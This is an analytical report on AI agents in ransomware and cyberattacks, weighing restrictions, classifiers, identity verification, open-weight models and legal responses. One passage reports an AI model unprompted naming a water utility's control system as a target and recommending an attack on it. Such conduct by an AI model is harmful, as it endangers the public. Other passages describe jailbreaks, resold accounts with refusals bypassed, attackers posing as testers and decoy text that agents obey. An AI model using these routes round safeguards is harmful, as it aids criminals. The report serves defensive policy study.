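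But better software would not prevent every break-in, because criminals often get in with stolen passwords. A password they have already bought would still work even if the software were perfectly repaired.

### Agents that investigate alarms

Defenders can also use agents against attacks that involve no software flaw. Security software raises far more alarms than a small team can examine. An agent can investigate each one, following the same loop as an attacker's agent. It can fetch the login records, check what else the account has done, look at the machine involved and give an analyst a conclusion with the evidence behind it.

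There is less evidence that agents help detect and stop attacks than that they help find flaws. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank, one of the Glasswing partners, detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single success, reported by the model's developer without figures for missed frauds or delayed honest transfers. The intrusion-detection trial by Tariq and colleagues offers some independent support, but its participants worked on test cases.

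Just as a fix has to be installed, someone has to act on a correct warning, which in Sophos's example could take the customer two days. Letting the agent disconnect the affected machine avoids that delay, but a false alarm could then cut off a hospital's computers. Such mistakes do less harm to an attacker, whose agent can move on to another victim.

### How to weigh the two sides

Developers and governments mostly decide on particular restrictions on agents. For each one, they need to know how much harm it would prevent, how much benefit it would remove and who would lose out. Comparing the total benefit to honest users with the total harm done by criminals would be more useful for deciding whether agents should exist at all.

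Suppose agents bring honest users $20 billion of benefit a year and criminals use them to do $1 billion of harm. These figures are invented.

| Restriction | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell agents only to large companies | 30%, or $300 million | 40%, or $8 billion | $7.7 billion worse |
| Refuse all security work | 25%, or $250 million | 3%, or $600 million | $350 million worse |
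| Refuse a few requests with almost no honest use | 20%, or $200 million | 0.1%, or $20 million | $180 million better |

Total benefit is 20 times total harm in every row, but only one of the restrictions is worth having. A restriction is worth having if the share of harm it prevents, divided by the share of benefit it removes, is greater than the ratio of total benefit to total harm.

The share of harm that a restriction prevents is easy to overestimate. If half the criminals it blocks switch to another model and do just as well, it prevents only half as much harm as it seems to. Refusing security work may also lead to attacks through flaws that defenders no longer find. The $600 million in the example includes the cost of those attacks. If that cost were large enough, the restriction would increase crime.

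Under Glasswing, Anthropic temporarily kept Mythos Preview from the public, and so from most honest users, while its partners repaired their software. The more repairs people installed before attackers had a similar model, the more useful the delay was, and Anthropic warned that rival companies might release one within six to 12 months. Giving verified defenders fuller access than the public is likewise meant to reduce what honest users lose from restrictions without helping criminals.

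Official statistics give only a rough idea of the harm. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded losses of $16.6 billion for 2024. That total does not separate out crimes that involved AI, and it includes many frauds in which nobody broke into a computer. For ransomware alone, the center recorded about $12.5 million, which is less than seven times the average payment Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026. The center's figure leaves out lost business and repair costs, and some victims gave no amount.

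A small cost to each honest user could cancel out a restriction's benefit. Suppose AI agents caused 5% of the $16.6 billion, and a restriction prevented a quarter of that, or about $208 million a year. If the restriction affected two million honest users, it would be worthwhile only if it cost them less than about $104 each per year. Some developers could lose that much in an afternoon if an agent mistakenly refused their requests. But the 5% is a guess, and the true figure may be much lower or higher.

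The benefits are no easier to put in dollars. He and colleagues measured accepted code changes but did not measure their value, and Demirer and colleagues found that extra apps had not increased total usage. Converting a 180% rise in coding activity directly into economic benefit will greatly exaggerate what a restriction would cost.

Dollar totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A software company and its customers benefit from faster coding, while the person harmed by an attack may be a hospital patient who has never used an agent. No figure for ransom payments would reflect the confusion in Irish hospitals after the attack on the country's health service. People willing to accept a small loss for many users to prevent a severe one for a few will support restrictions that fail the simple test.

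Restrictions also have unequal effects. A large bank can negotiate special access to a restricted model and employ people to install the fixes that result. A group of schools like the one 3AM attacked may have a single administrator, who can use only what anyone can buy.

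## Whether access to capable agents can be kept from criminals

Restrictions on AI agents help a school with a single administrator only if they keep the agents from criminals who might attack it. A developer can block criminals from the models it runs itself. People disagree about how many blocked criminals then give up and how many switch to a model that nobody supervises.

### Why developers have some control

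A few companies run the strongest models, on their own computers or those of cloud partners. A criminal who uses one of these models has to send every request to those computers, so the company can refuse it, record it or close the account. Nobody has that control over ordinary hacking software once a criminal has a copy.

Criminals also depend heavily on these companies. *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, a July 2026 report from the security software seller ThreatDown, examines websites that offer AI services to criminals. Most sold a mainstream model with its refusals bypassed or resold access to one at a markup, and some took payment and supplied nothing. Models that criminals had trained from scratch were "vanishingly rare". Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a similar market at the end of 2025. However, Rapid7, another security company, adds that some services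 use adapted open-weight models. Aur0ra's attackers also used models from several commercial developers.

SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* notes that ThreatDown did not establish that the AI companies knowingly supported these services. If the companies did not know, their existing checks missed criminal customers they could still cut off.

### Refusals, automatic blocks and bans

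Developers start by training a model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around this training, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built its tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models and so expected those models to do badly, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

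A failure rate of 8.5% would still be high against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards, and each attempt also gives a company another chance to notice the attacker.

Refusals have failed in real attacks too. ThreatDown describes an attacker who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in early 2026 to break into several Mexican government organisations. Without being asked, Claude identified a water utility's control system as a target and recommended attacking it, but the attacker did not succeed there.

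Developers add classifiers that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company responded in June when Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier handles techniques that nobody has reported.

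The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead.

Providers monitor for patterns across many requests, since a single step of an attack can look innocent. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect these patterns and reduce false alarms. Some businesses will dislike leaving confidential material with a supplier for that long. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

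A user's skill is hard to judge from the variety of their requests. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found that the least skilled users employed about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company used the study to improve its classifiers, which now screen for some of the activities it found, such as writing malware and extracting large amounts of data.

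A ban removes a user from one company's service, but often only after the user has done some harm, as with GTG-2002. The number of bans is a poor measure of success because it does not show how many people returned under another name or went to a competitor.

Sharing evidence could make it harder for banned users to move between companies. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant misuse and of serious jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic does not say how many attacks shared evidence has stopped.

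### When a tester and a thief ask for the same thing

Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, copying out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking in, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
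| Benign | Fixing known flaws, investigating alarms | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The second category causes the most trouble. A company may pay a tester to break into its network and see how far an intruder could get, and the tester needs the same help as a thief. Attackers have posed as authorised testers to get that help. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a classifier can't reliably detect either from a request's wording.

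Developers can release a model in stages, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It then planned to offer the model's advanced security functions to a small group of testers before other approved defenders.

The other response is to check who the users are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October, has three levels. The first covers defensive work such as investigating attacks, and is open to organisations and to individuals who can show government photo identification. The second covers authorised break-in tests and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. The third covers tests of systems such as power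 grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

Extortion remains forbidden at every level. Anthropic aims to review first-level applications within two days and second-level applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed second-level reviews. A school administrator with a paid account could apply for defensive access, but because reviews take time, it would be better to apply before an attack.

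OpenAI began a similar scheme in February. The company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the scheme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wants to grant access by objective criteria, because it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access in August. Daybreak Blue removes the automatic blocks from a general model for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security research. OpenAI measured how often each model complied with advanced requests, such as developing ways to exploit software flaws.

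| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the automatic blocks made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused. Only people who had passed OpenAI's checks for the second level got most of their requests answered. The test measured how often the model helped, so it does not show how many honest testers or criminals pass the checks.

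Verification also makes an approved account a more attractive target for theft. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have had to sign in with a physical security key since September or return to ordinary access. Anthropic also requires stronger login protection, and its members must let it retain their data, with limited exceptions. These measures make theft harder, but a dishonest employee of an approved firm would pass most of them. Developers therefore still need to monitor verified users, and OpenAI continued to block its approved users from stealing logins or attacking other people's systems.

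### Where a blocked criminal can go

Open-weight models are the most serious obstacle to restricting access. Their developers can't monitor use or ban anyone, and people with expertise can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version.

In July 2026, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose publishers labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. Together they had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Publishers added 75 such models in July 2025 and 611 in June 2026. The monthly number peaked at 822 in April 2026.

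These figures show that models advertised as having no safeguards are easy to find, but not how many criminals use them. SecurityBuzz notes that one person or automated system may download the same model repeatedly. People also want models without refusals for lawful purposes, including fiction and security research. ThreatDown relied on the publishers' labels. Removing a weak model's refusals also does not make it good at hacking.

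The threat depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones. According to ThreatDown, Anthropic's chief executive estimated in May that Chinese models as capable as Mythos would be widely available in six to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. This is a forecast by a competitor of the Chinese developers. Axios reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the leading commercial models in hacking ability.

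Criminals still preferred Claude and ChatGPT, according to Aaron Walton of Expel, because open-weight models take a lot of expertise and computing power to run. Flashpoint, however, described criminals running models on their own machines. The two accounts could both be right if the more capable criminals have moved first. In that case, restrictions on commercial models would mostly hold back beginners, at least until open-weight models become easier to run.

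A criminal can also keep using commercial models through a stolen or resold account. The developer can see the requests but may attribute them to the account's rightful owner or to a reseller with many customers. Closing a reseller's account could cut off many criminals at once, but closing a stolen account may mainly inconvenience its owner.

Even a long lag would protect some victims more than others. Once an open-weight model can break into a neglected network, keeping a better model from criminals does little to protect that network. It does more for carefully secured systems, which only the newest models may be able to break into.

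### What happened after ARTEX was withdrawn

Autumn-27, the pseudonymous author of ARTEX, the free agent system in the FBI's November warning, removed its code from GitHub on 8 October. In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) quotes the author as saying that attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The author planned to stop updating the system and keep any future code private. Cox also spoke to several people who were still distributing copies.

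The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that 7,596 of the 8,427 exposed control panels first appeared after the code was taken down. Fewer than ten new panels a week appeared in August, but 900 to 1,300 a week appeared after the removal. An English translation was published on the day of the removal.

The count proves that withdrawing the original did not stop copies from spreading, but not that the withdrawal caused the increase. The remaining 831 panels appeared before the withdrawal, and since so few appeared in August, most must date from the five or so weeks just before it, at roughly 140 a week. Use was therefore already growing quickly. Publicity from Microsoft and the FBI followed in October and November. Nobody knows how many panels would have appeared if the author had left the code up.

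The count of 8,427 panels also doesn't measure crime, because many belonged to researchers and testers. It counts a panel twice if it moved to another server, and it leaves out panels hidden from the internet. Half of the panels stayed visible for no more than eight days. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the count, which is a better guide to how many were in use at one time.

ARTEX also depends on a separate language model, which users have to choose and connect. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and a system like ARTEX to the rest of the car. If users choose a commercial model, its developer can still refuse their requests or close their account, even though ARTEX's author has lost control of the code. Nobody can do either if users run an open-weight model themselves.

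The episode is therefore good evidence that people can't recall published software, and by extension the published files of an open-weight model. It is weaker evidence about restrictions on models that companies run themselves, because the count doesn't show which models people connected. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports a similar case, in which another developer withdrew a free security-testing system in November after attackers misused it, but independent copies remain available.

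### Whether the delay is worth the refusals

Defenders bear much of the burden of restriction. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with users more at launch than it ultimately wants, and sometimes to stop work with no obvious connection to security.

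False alarms are numerous partly because honest users far outnumber criminals. Suppose criminals send 100 of every 100,000 security requests, and a classifier blocks 99% of theirs but also 5% of everyone else's. It would block 99 criminal requests and 4,995 honest ones, or about 50 honest requests for each criminal one. If verified users sent 80% of the honest requests and the classifier let them all through, it would block only 999 honest requests. This reduction is the best argument for identity checks, as long as few criminals get verified.

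Too many false alarms can also drive users away. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a September update cut security-related interruptions by roughly 60% per session for some users. The drop could have come from more accurate classifiers or from Anthropic accepting more risk.

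Restriction mostly delays criminals, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a new model can find 1,200 flaws in important software, and defenders using it repair 100 a month. If the model's refusals slow them by a fifth, they repair 80. Exposure can be measured in "flaw-months", where one flaw-month is one flaw left unrepaired for a month while criminals have an equally good model.

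| Invented case | Exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|
| No restriction; criminals get the model at once | 7,200 |
| Restriction slows defenders, but criminals get round it at once | 9,000 |
| Restriction slows defenders and delays criminals by six months | 3,240 |

In this example, the restriction is worthwhile if it delays criminals by more than about seven weeks. If verified access cut defenders' slowdown from 20% to 5%, a delay of about ten days would be enough. The calculation leaves out the harm criminals do by other means and assumes that people install each repair immediately.

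Given estimates of how far open-weight models lag, restrictions could plausibly delay criminals' access to the newest abilities by several months. Criminals already have models good enough for ordinary break-ins with stolen passwords, so further refusals there may gain almost no time. This favours tight limits on a few of the newest and most dangerous functions, quick verification for defenders, few blocks on routine security work, and loosening each limit once models without provider oversight can do the same thing.

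Anthropic partly follows this reasoning. It aims to let Fable 5 find many of the flaws that other widely available models can find, but to block it from finding flaws they cannot. This boundary is hard to keep up to date as other models improve.

### What the law requires, and the case for open weights

In the United States, much of this system depends on companies' own commitments. According to ThreatDown, an executive order of 2 June directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also created a way for the government to examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Anthropic has promised the government this access and is working towards a shared voluntary standard, but it wants legislation that applies equally to all leading developers.

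The government has also used its existing export powers. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack that had caused the alarm. If that is right, the suspension kept honest users from useful models for more than two weeks without denying criminals anything they could not get elsewhere.

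Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight models, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California passed a law the same year requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. These laws can influence what a company does before it publishes a model, but no law can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

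Advocates of open-weight models dispute that publishing a model should be judged by whether criminals might use it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. The paper found too little research to estimate this risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. Criminals currently prefer Claude and ChatGPT, which suggests that the added harm has been modest so far. But the paper predates the agents that now carry out attacks, and the added harm could grow quickly once an open-weight model does the same work without supervision.

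Open models also help defenders. A hospital can examine stolen patient records on its own computers without sending them to a company that keeps the data for 30 days. A security team can use an open model when a commercial one refuses, and can keep using it even if an export order suddenly cuts off access to commercial models. These advantages best justify publishing a model when criminals already have its abilities. A developer about to publish a model that is much better at hacking than any other open one has more reason to wait, because it can't take the model back later.

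### What would show that restriction works

The best evidence would come from following criminals after a developer blocks them. If investigators recovered more files like Aur0ra's, they could see whether attackers stopped, lost weeks or switched models the same day. They could also compare how many networks the attackers entered before and after switching. A fall in one company's misuse figures would not be enough to show that blocking worked, since the same people might be using a model that nobody monitors.

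Changes in safeguards can help show whether restrictions work. Anthropic loosened its security blocks for some users in September 2026. If harmful use by those users did not rise afterwards relative to use by customers whose blocks stayed the same, the stricter blocks had probably prevented little. The prices of stolen and resold accounts would also be useful evidence, because effective restrictions should make access to a capable model more expensive or less reliable for criminals than for honest customers. However, prices can also rise because more criminals want access.

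A controlled trial could measure the effect more directly. Researchers could give similar people the same attack challenges on isolated systems with a commercial agent and its safeguards, the same agent without safeguards, an open-weight agent, or no AI. If people with the open-weight agent did as well as people with the commercial agent without safeguards, the safeguards would provide very little protection. RAND's earlier trial recorded how many refusals its participants met but did not make this comparison.

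Developers could supply much of the missing information by publishing how long banned users had been active, how many came back, how much legitimate work their classifiers blocked and how often someone misused a verified account. Outside auditors would need to check these figures, because a company can make its safeguards look better by counting only the misuse it catches.

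## Protecting victims and pursuing offenders

A hospital can make itself harder to extort without waiting for better evidence about restrictions on AI. A phishing-resistant login keeps out a thief whether they use a commercial model, an open-weight model or no model at all. Restrictions have to work at every developer whose model is good enough to help an attacker, and they do nothing about attacks in which AI makes no difference.

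### The argument for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which covers AI risks in general, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for protections that don't depend on how a model behaves or who can get it, because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today".

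*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives two reasons not to rely only on limiting AI systems. Limits become less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and they obstruct good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For ransomware, these could be arresting extortionists, securing logins and restoring backups.

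Defences also protect against attacks that don't use AI agents. Suppose, for illustration, that agents account for a fifth of all ransomware damage. A restriction on agents that prevented a quarter of that damage would reduce the total by 5%. A defence that prevented a tenth of the damage from every kind of attack would reduce it by 10%.

The weakness of the argument is that defences may arrive late, even if they are the better choice in the long term. Kapoor and colleagues also hold that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, finds that many safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after its invention. A hospital needs a budget, a supplier and staff time to replace its login system, while an extortionist can start using a free agent immediately. That risk is a good reason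 to delay criminals' access as well. Kapoor and colleagues don't ask anyone to choose between the two approaches, since they favour a broad portfolio of defences.

### Which measures stop which part of an attack

| Measure | What it can stop | If attacks get faster |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates | Entry through a known flaw | Loses value unless updates get faster too |
| Phishing-resistant logins | Entry with a stolen or guessed password | Keeps most of its value |
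| Limited privileges | Lateral movement, and theft from other systems | Keeps its value where there are few gaps |
| Tested offline backups | Pressure to pay for a key | Keeps most of its value |
| Fast response | Any stage the attacker has not yet reached | Loses the most value |

The best figures on several of these measures come from *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by Sophos, which sells some of these defences. All 2,158 organisations surveyed had suffered ransomware attacks, so the survey can't show how many attacks a measure prevented.

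Attackers first got in through software flaws in 18% of the attacks, down from 32% a year earlier. Keeping all software up to date would therefore have blocked the initial break-in for fewer than one in five victims. The share could rise again, since agents make old flaws easier to exploit. Clark notes that JadePuffer's agent used flaws several years old against its main target, and argues that attackers can use agents to try every old flaw on every neglected system with almost no effort.

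Phishing, stolen logins and password guessing accounted for 53% of the attacks. A passkey is a kind of phishing-resistant login that keeps a secret on the user's device and works only with the genuine website. The user has no password or code to type into a fake site, and an agent gains nothing by making attempts faster. Yet 51% of the victims whose attackers had used stolen logins already had passkeys somewhere in the organisation. The passkeys may have protected only some accounts, and an attacker can sometimes steal the token that keeps a user signed in. A fair test would compare break-ins to accounts with and without passkeys.

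The evidence for limiting account privileges comes mostly from individual cases. JadePuffer's agent reached the database from the open internet with full administrator rights, and Aur0ra's agents found passwords in shared folders. If an account can open only what its owner needs, an agent that takes it over can read less and reach fewer systems. Repeated attempts don't weaken this limit, but the FBI has warned that agents are good at combining small configuration mistakes, so one forgotten account may be enough to defeat it.

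Adopting some defences can also mean weakening others. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean authorities are considering easing the rules on separating banks' networks so that banks can use AI defences. Separation slows even an undetected intruder, whereas an AI defence has to detect the intruder in time.

The evidence for backups is stronger. Of the organisations whose data criminals had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier. But 48% paid the ransom, so at least 14% did both. Their backups may have been incomplete or too slow to restore, which are problems that testing can reveal. Keeping a copy offline also matters because attackers look for backups, as Aur0ra's operators told their agents to do. Backups can't prevent the publication of stolen files, and about 29% of the organisations with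 encrypted data had also had data stolen.

Sophos found that attackers encrypted data in 50% of cases when the victim's firewall, which filters traffic in and out of a network, detected them before the ransomware ran, 65% when it detected them only afterwards and 71% when it never did. Organisations with early warnings may also have had better staff and equipment, so the warning probably explains only part of the difference. Half of those with an early warning still had their data encrypted, which suggests that many did not or could not act on it in time.

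According to Markovic, Sophos concluded from the Aur0ra case that updates, phishing-resistant logins and monitoring still work, but that success depends on a quick response. Faster attacks therefore harm response the most, unless defenders accept the risks of isolating machines automatically.

### What agents reveal to defenders

Attackers' agents can also give defenders new information. JadePuffer's agent wrote comments explaining why it had picked particular databases. Clark thinks defenders should use such comments because they can show an attacker's aims without hours of reconstruction. But the comments can also mislead defenders. A company that believed JadePuffer's unconfirmed note about a backup would have told its customers about a data theft that may never have happened.

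Timing is another clue, as in the JadePuffer and 3AM cases. Defenders can also plant text or false logins where honest staff have no reason to look. JadePuffer's agent acted on such text. Few honest users will touch these decoys, so a company can respond automatically when someone does, with less risk of a mistake.

These signs may not last. Operators can tell a model to leave out the comments, and STAC6994 has already used agents to test its tools against security software. Developers are also trying to stop agents from obeying commands hidden in documents and web pages, because such commands endanger honest users. As these defences improve, planted text will work less often against criminals' agents. And as employees run more agents, machine-like behaviour on a network will be weaker evidence of an attack. Harmless developer tools have already caused false alarms at Sophos.

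Decoy logins should stay useful for longer, because any attempt to use one is suspicious, whether it comes from a person or an agent. Timing may also remain somewhat useful, because an attacker who slows an agent to a human pace to avoid notice gives defenders back some of the time they had lost to its speed.

### Seven arrests in South Korea

On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people accused of using AI to steal data and extort its owners. 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, calls this the first arrest in South Korea for mass hacking with generative AI. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), the group allegedly began in September 2025 and took 8.2 million pieces of personal data from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies.

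The case allows a rare comparison of one suspect's hacking before and after he had AI agents. Police say the alleged ringleader, 32, began with a program that scans websites for flaws. At the end of August 2026 he added an AI coding agent and the free agent system ARTEX. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that he then broke into 60 companies in 44 days. That leaves about 30 victims for the previous year, so his rate rose roughly sixteenfold. Police said an attack on this scale used to take a whole hacking organisation.

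This case is some of the best evidence that one criminal with agents can do the work of a team, though it rests on police allegations that no court has tested. Investigators may have missed more of the earlier break-ins than the later ones, and the suspect may have spent more hours on the later break-ins or had more help.

The case is much weaker evidence that agents make beginners dangerous, because the suspect had spent three years carrying out simulated attacks at a security company. According to the headline of 유's article, "anyone can hack" has become reality, and the suspect did study arts and physical education and teach himself from videos and blogs.

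The group demanded small ransoms, asking 38 organisations for a combined 360 million won, an average of about $7,200 each. This fits the prediction that cheaper attacks make smaller victims worthwhile, though neither report gives the group's demands from before it used agents.

Two-thirds of the known victims were attacked in the last 44 days, so an arrest six weeks earlier would have spared most of them. Each week of delay in an investigation does more harm when an operator can do more in that time. Only 15 organisations had reported being harmed when police announced the case.

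### Who answers for what an agent does

The alleged ringleader faces charges of extortion, attempted extortion and violating South Korea's network law. Prosecutors don't need a special AI offence, because a person who directs an agent can be responsible for what the agent is used to do.

British law fits hacking by AI agents well, though it long predates them. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The intent does not have to concern any particular computer, so an operator who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find cannot use ignorance of who the victims were as a defence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who knowingly send a command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, as well as extortion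 that threatens such damage.

Cases are harder when the person did not intend a break-in, for example when an authorised tester's agent strays into another company's network. Suppliers are also harder to prosecute than attackers. In Britain, supplying a hacking tool is an offence only if the supplier intended it for criminal use or believed such use was likely. That would be difficult to prove against someone who built an agent for honest security testers.

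Identifying the operator is usually a bigger obstacle than the wording of the law. The records that agents keep of their work can help investigators do this. Lee reports that a record of an AI coding session provided a clue about who attacked at least five South Korean lenders in the autumn. On 8 October, police were still trying to determine whether the attacker was one person or a group.

Investigators can also trace ransom payments, because an operator who uses an AI agent to speed up a break-in still has to collect the money. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* describes an exposed server that revealed an Aur0ra operator's tools, AI-assisted planning and negotiations with a victim who agreed to pay. CloudSEK and the blockchain analysts TRM Labs followed the payment into a laundering network that handled money from several victims.

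Police then have to reach the suspect. In July, an Armenian man extradited from Ukraine pleaded guilty to his part in the Ryuk ransomware operation (Muncaster, 2026, *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge*). Suspects in Russia are harder to pursue, and the British government says most of the ransomware groups that target the UK are based there. Since 2024, Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals, which can restrict their money and travel but does not put them in prison.

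If agents replace accomplices, police will have fewer people who might inform on an operator and fewer leaked chats to read. But each arrest will remove more of the criminals' capacity, because there may be nobody left to carry on.

### The dispute over ransom payments

Paying a ransom can be the best choice for one victim but still make everyone else less safe, because it funds further attacks and shows that they are profitable. This is the main argument for banning payments. A ban could also protect a hospital manager, for example, from pressure, since criminals have little reason to threaten someone who cannot legally pay.

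On 3 December 2026, the British government announced a ban on ransom payments by the public sector and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the measures will go into the National Security Bill, so the ban is not yet law. Other businesses will still be allowed to pay unless a payment would breach sanctions.

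Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and report again after 28 days. The government had earlier wanted every victim to report attacks and to give notice before paying, so that it could block illegal payments. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that victims will now have to disclose payments only after making them.

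Critics doubt that a partial ban will deter opportunistic attackers. The government will not publish a full list of critical operators for security reasons. A spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter criminals who can't tell which victims it covers. Hospitals, schools and councils are easier to recognise, but criminals who avoid them may attack private companies instead.

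In the earlier break-even example, an agent lowered the smallest ransom worth pursuing from $600,000 to $150,000. If a ban on ransom payments stopped one in ten of the victims who would otherwise pay from doing so, and criminals could not tell which, that figure would rise only to about $167,000. The number of victims who pay would have to fall by 75% to bring it back to $600,000. A ban on payments by public bodies might prevent a disproportionate share of payments, because state and local governments in Sophos's survey paid unusually often. But criminals who lose income may attack more people, at least for a while, as ESET's figures for early 2026 suggest.

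If victims could not buy decryption keys, those without working backups would suffer most of the harm. In Sophos's survey, about a third of the organisations whose data had been encrypted did not use backups to recover it. Without a key, some of them could have lost the data for good.

A ban could also make payments harder to detect. In October, US prosecutors charged the owner of a Florida recovery company with fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026). They allege that he falsely claimed he could decrypt ransomware without paying criminals. He has not been convicted, but the case shows how hard it can be for a client, let alone a regulator, to know where a recovery fee goes.

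Reporting duties are less controversial, and other countries already have them. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. The EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A 2022 US law gives critical-infrastructure operators 24 hours to report a ransom payment, but leaves the start date to a later rule by CISA.

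Reports can help police link victims of the same operator, which matters when one person can attack 60 companies in six weeks. The effect of reporting on crime will be hard to measure, because a new duty to report raises the number of recorded attacks even if the real number is falling. Reporting in Britain starts from a low level, with just over 300 voluntary reports in the past year from businesses that the new duty would not cover.

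### Victims who cannot afford the advice

In Sophos's survey, organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, while those with more than 3,000 stopped 46%. Sophos says the smallest are falling further behind. Staffing budgets can't fully explain the gap, since 43% of the smallest organisations and 40% of the largest blamed a shortage of people. The survey left out organisations with fewer than 100 employees, which include many schools and clinics.

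Giving community organisations free software may achieve little. Tech Policy Press' *Project Kaleidoscope* argues that those which already put off updates will not find time to train and run their own defensive agents. It cites a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security programme as those working alone. Finishing a programme does not guarantee that an attack will fail, but it gives more protection than leaving the programme unfinished.

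Hospitals have reason to be careful with automated alarms. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A security agent with similar faults would need constant checking by specialists, which a small hospital doesn't have.

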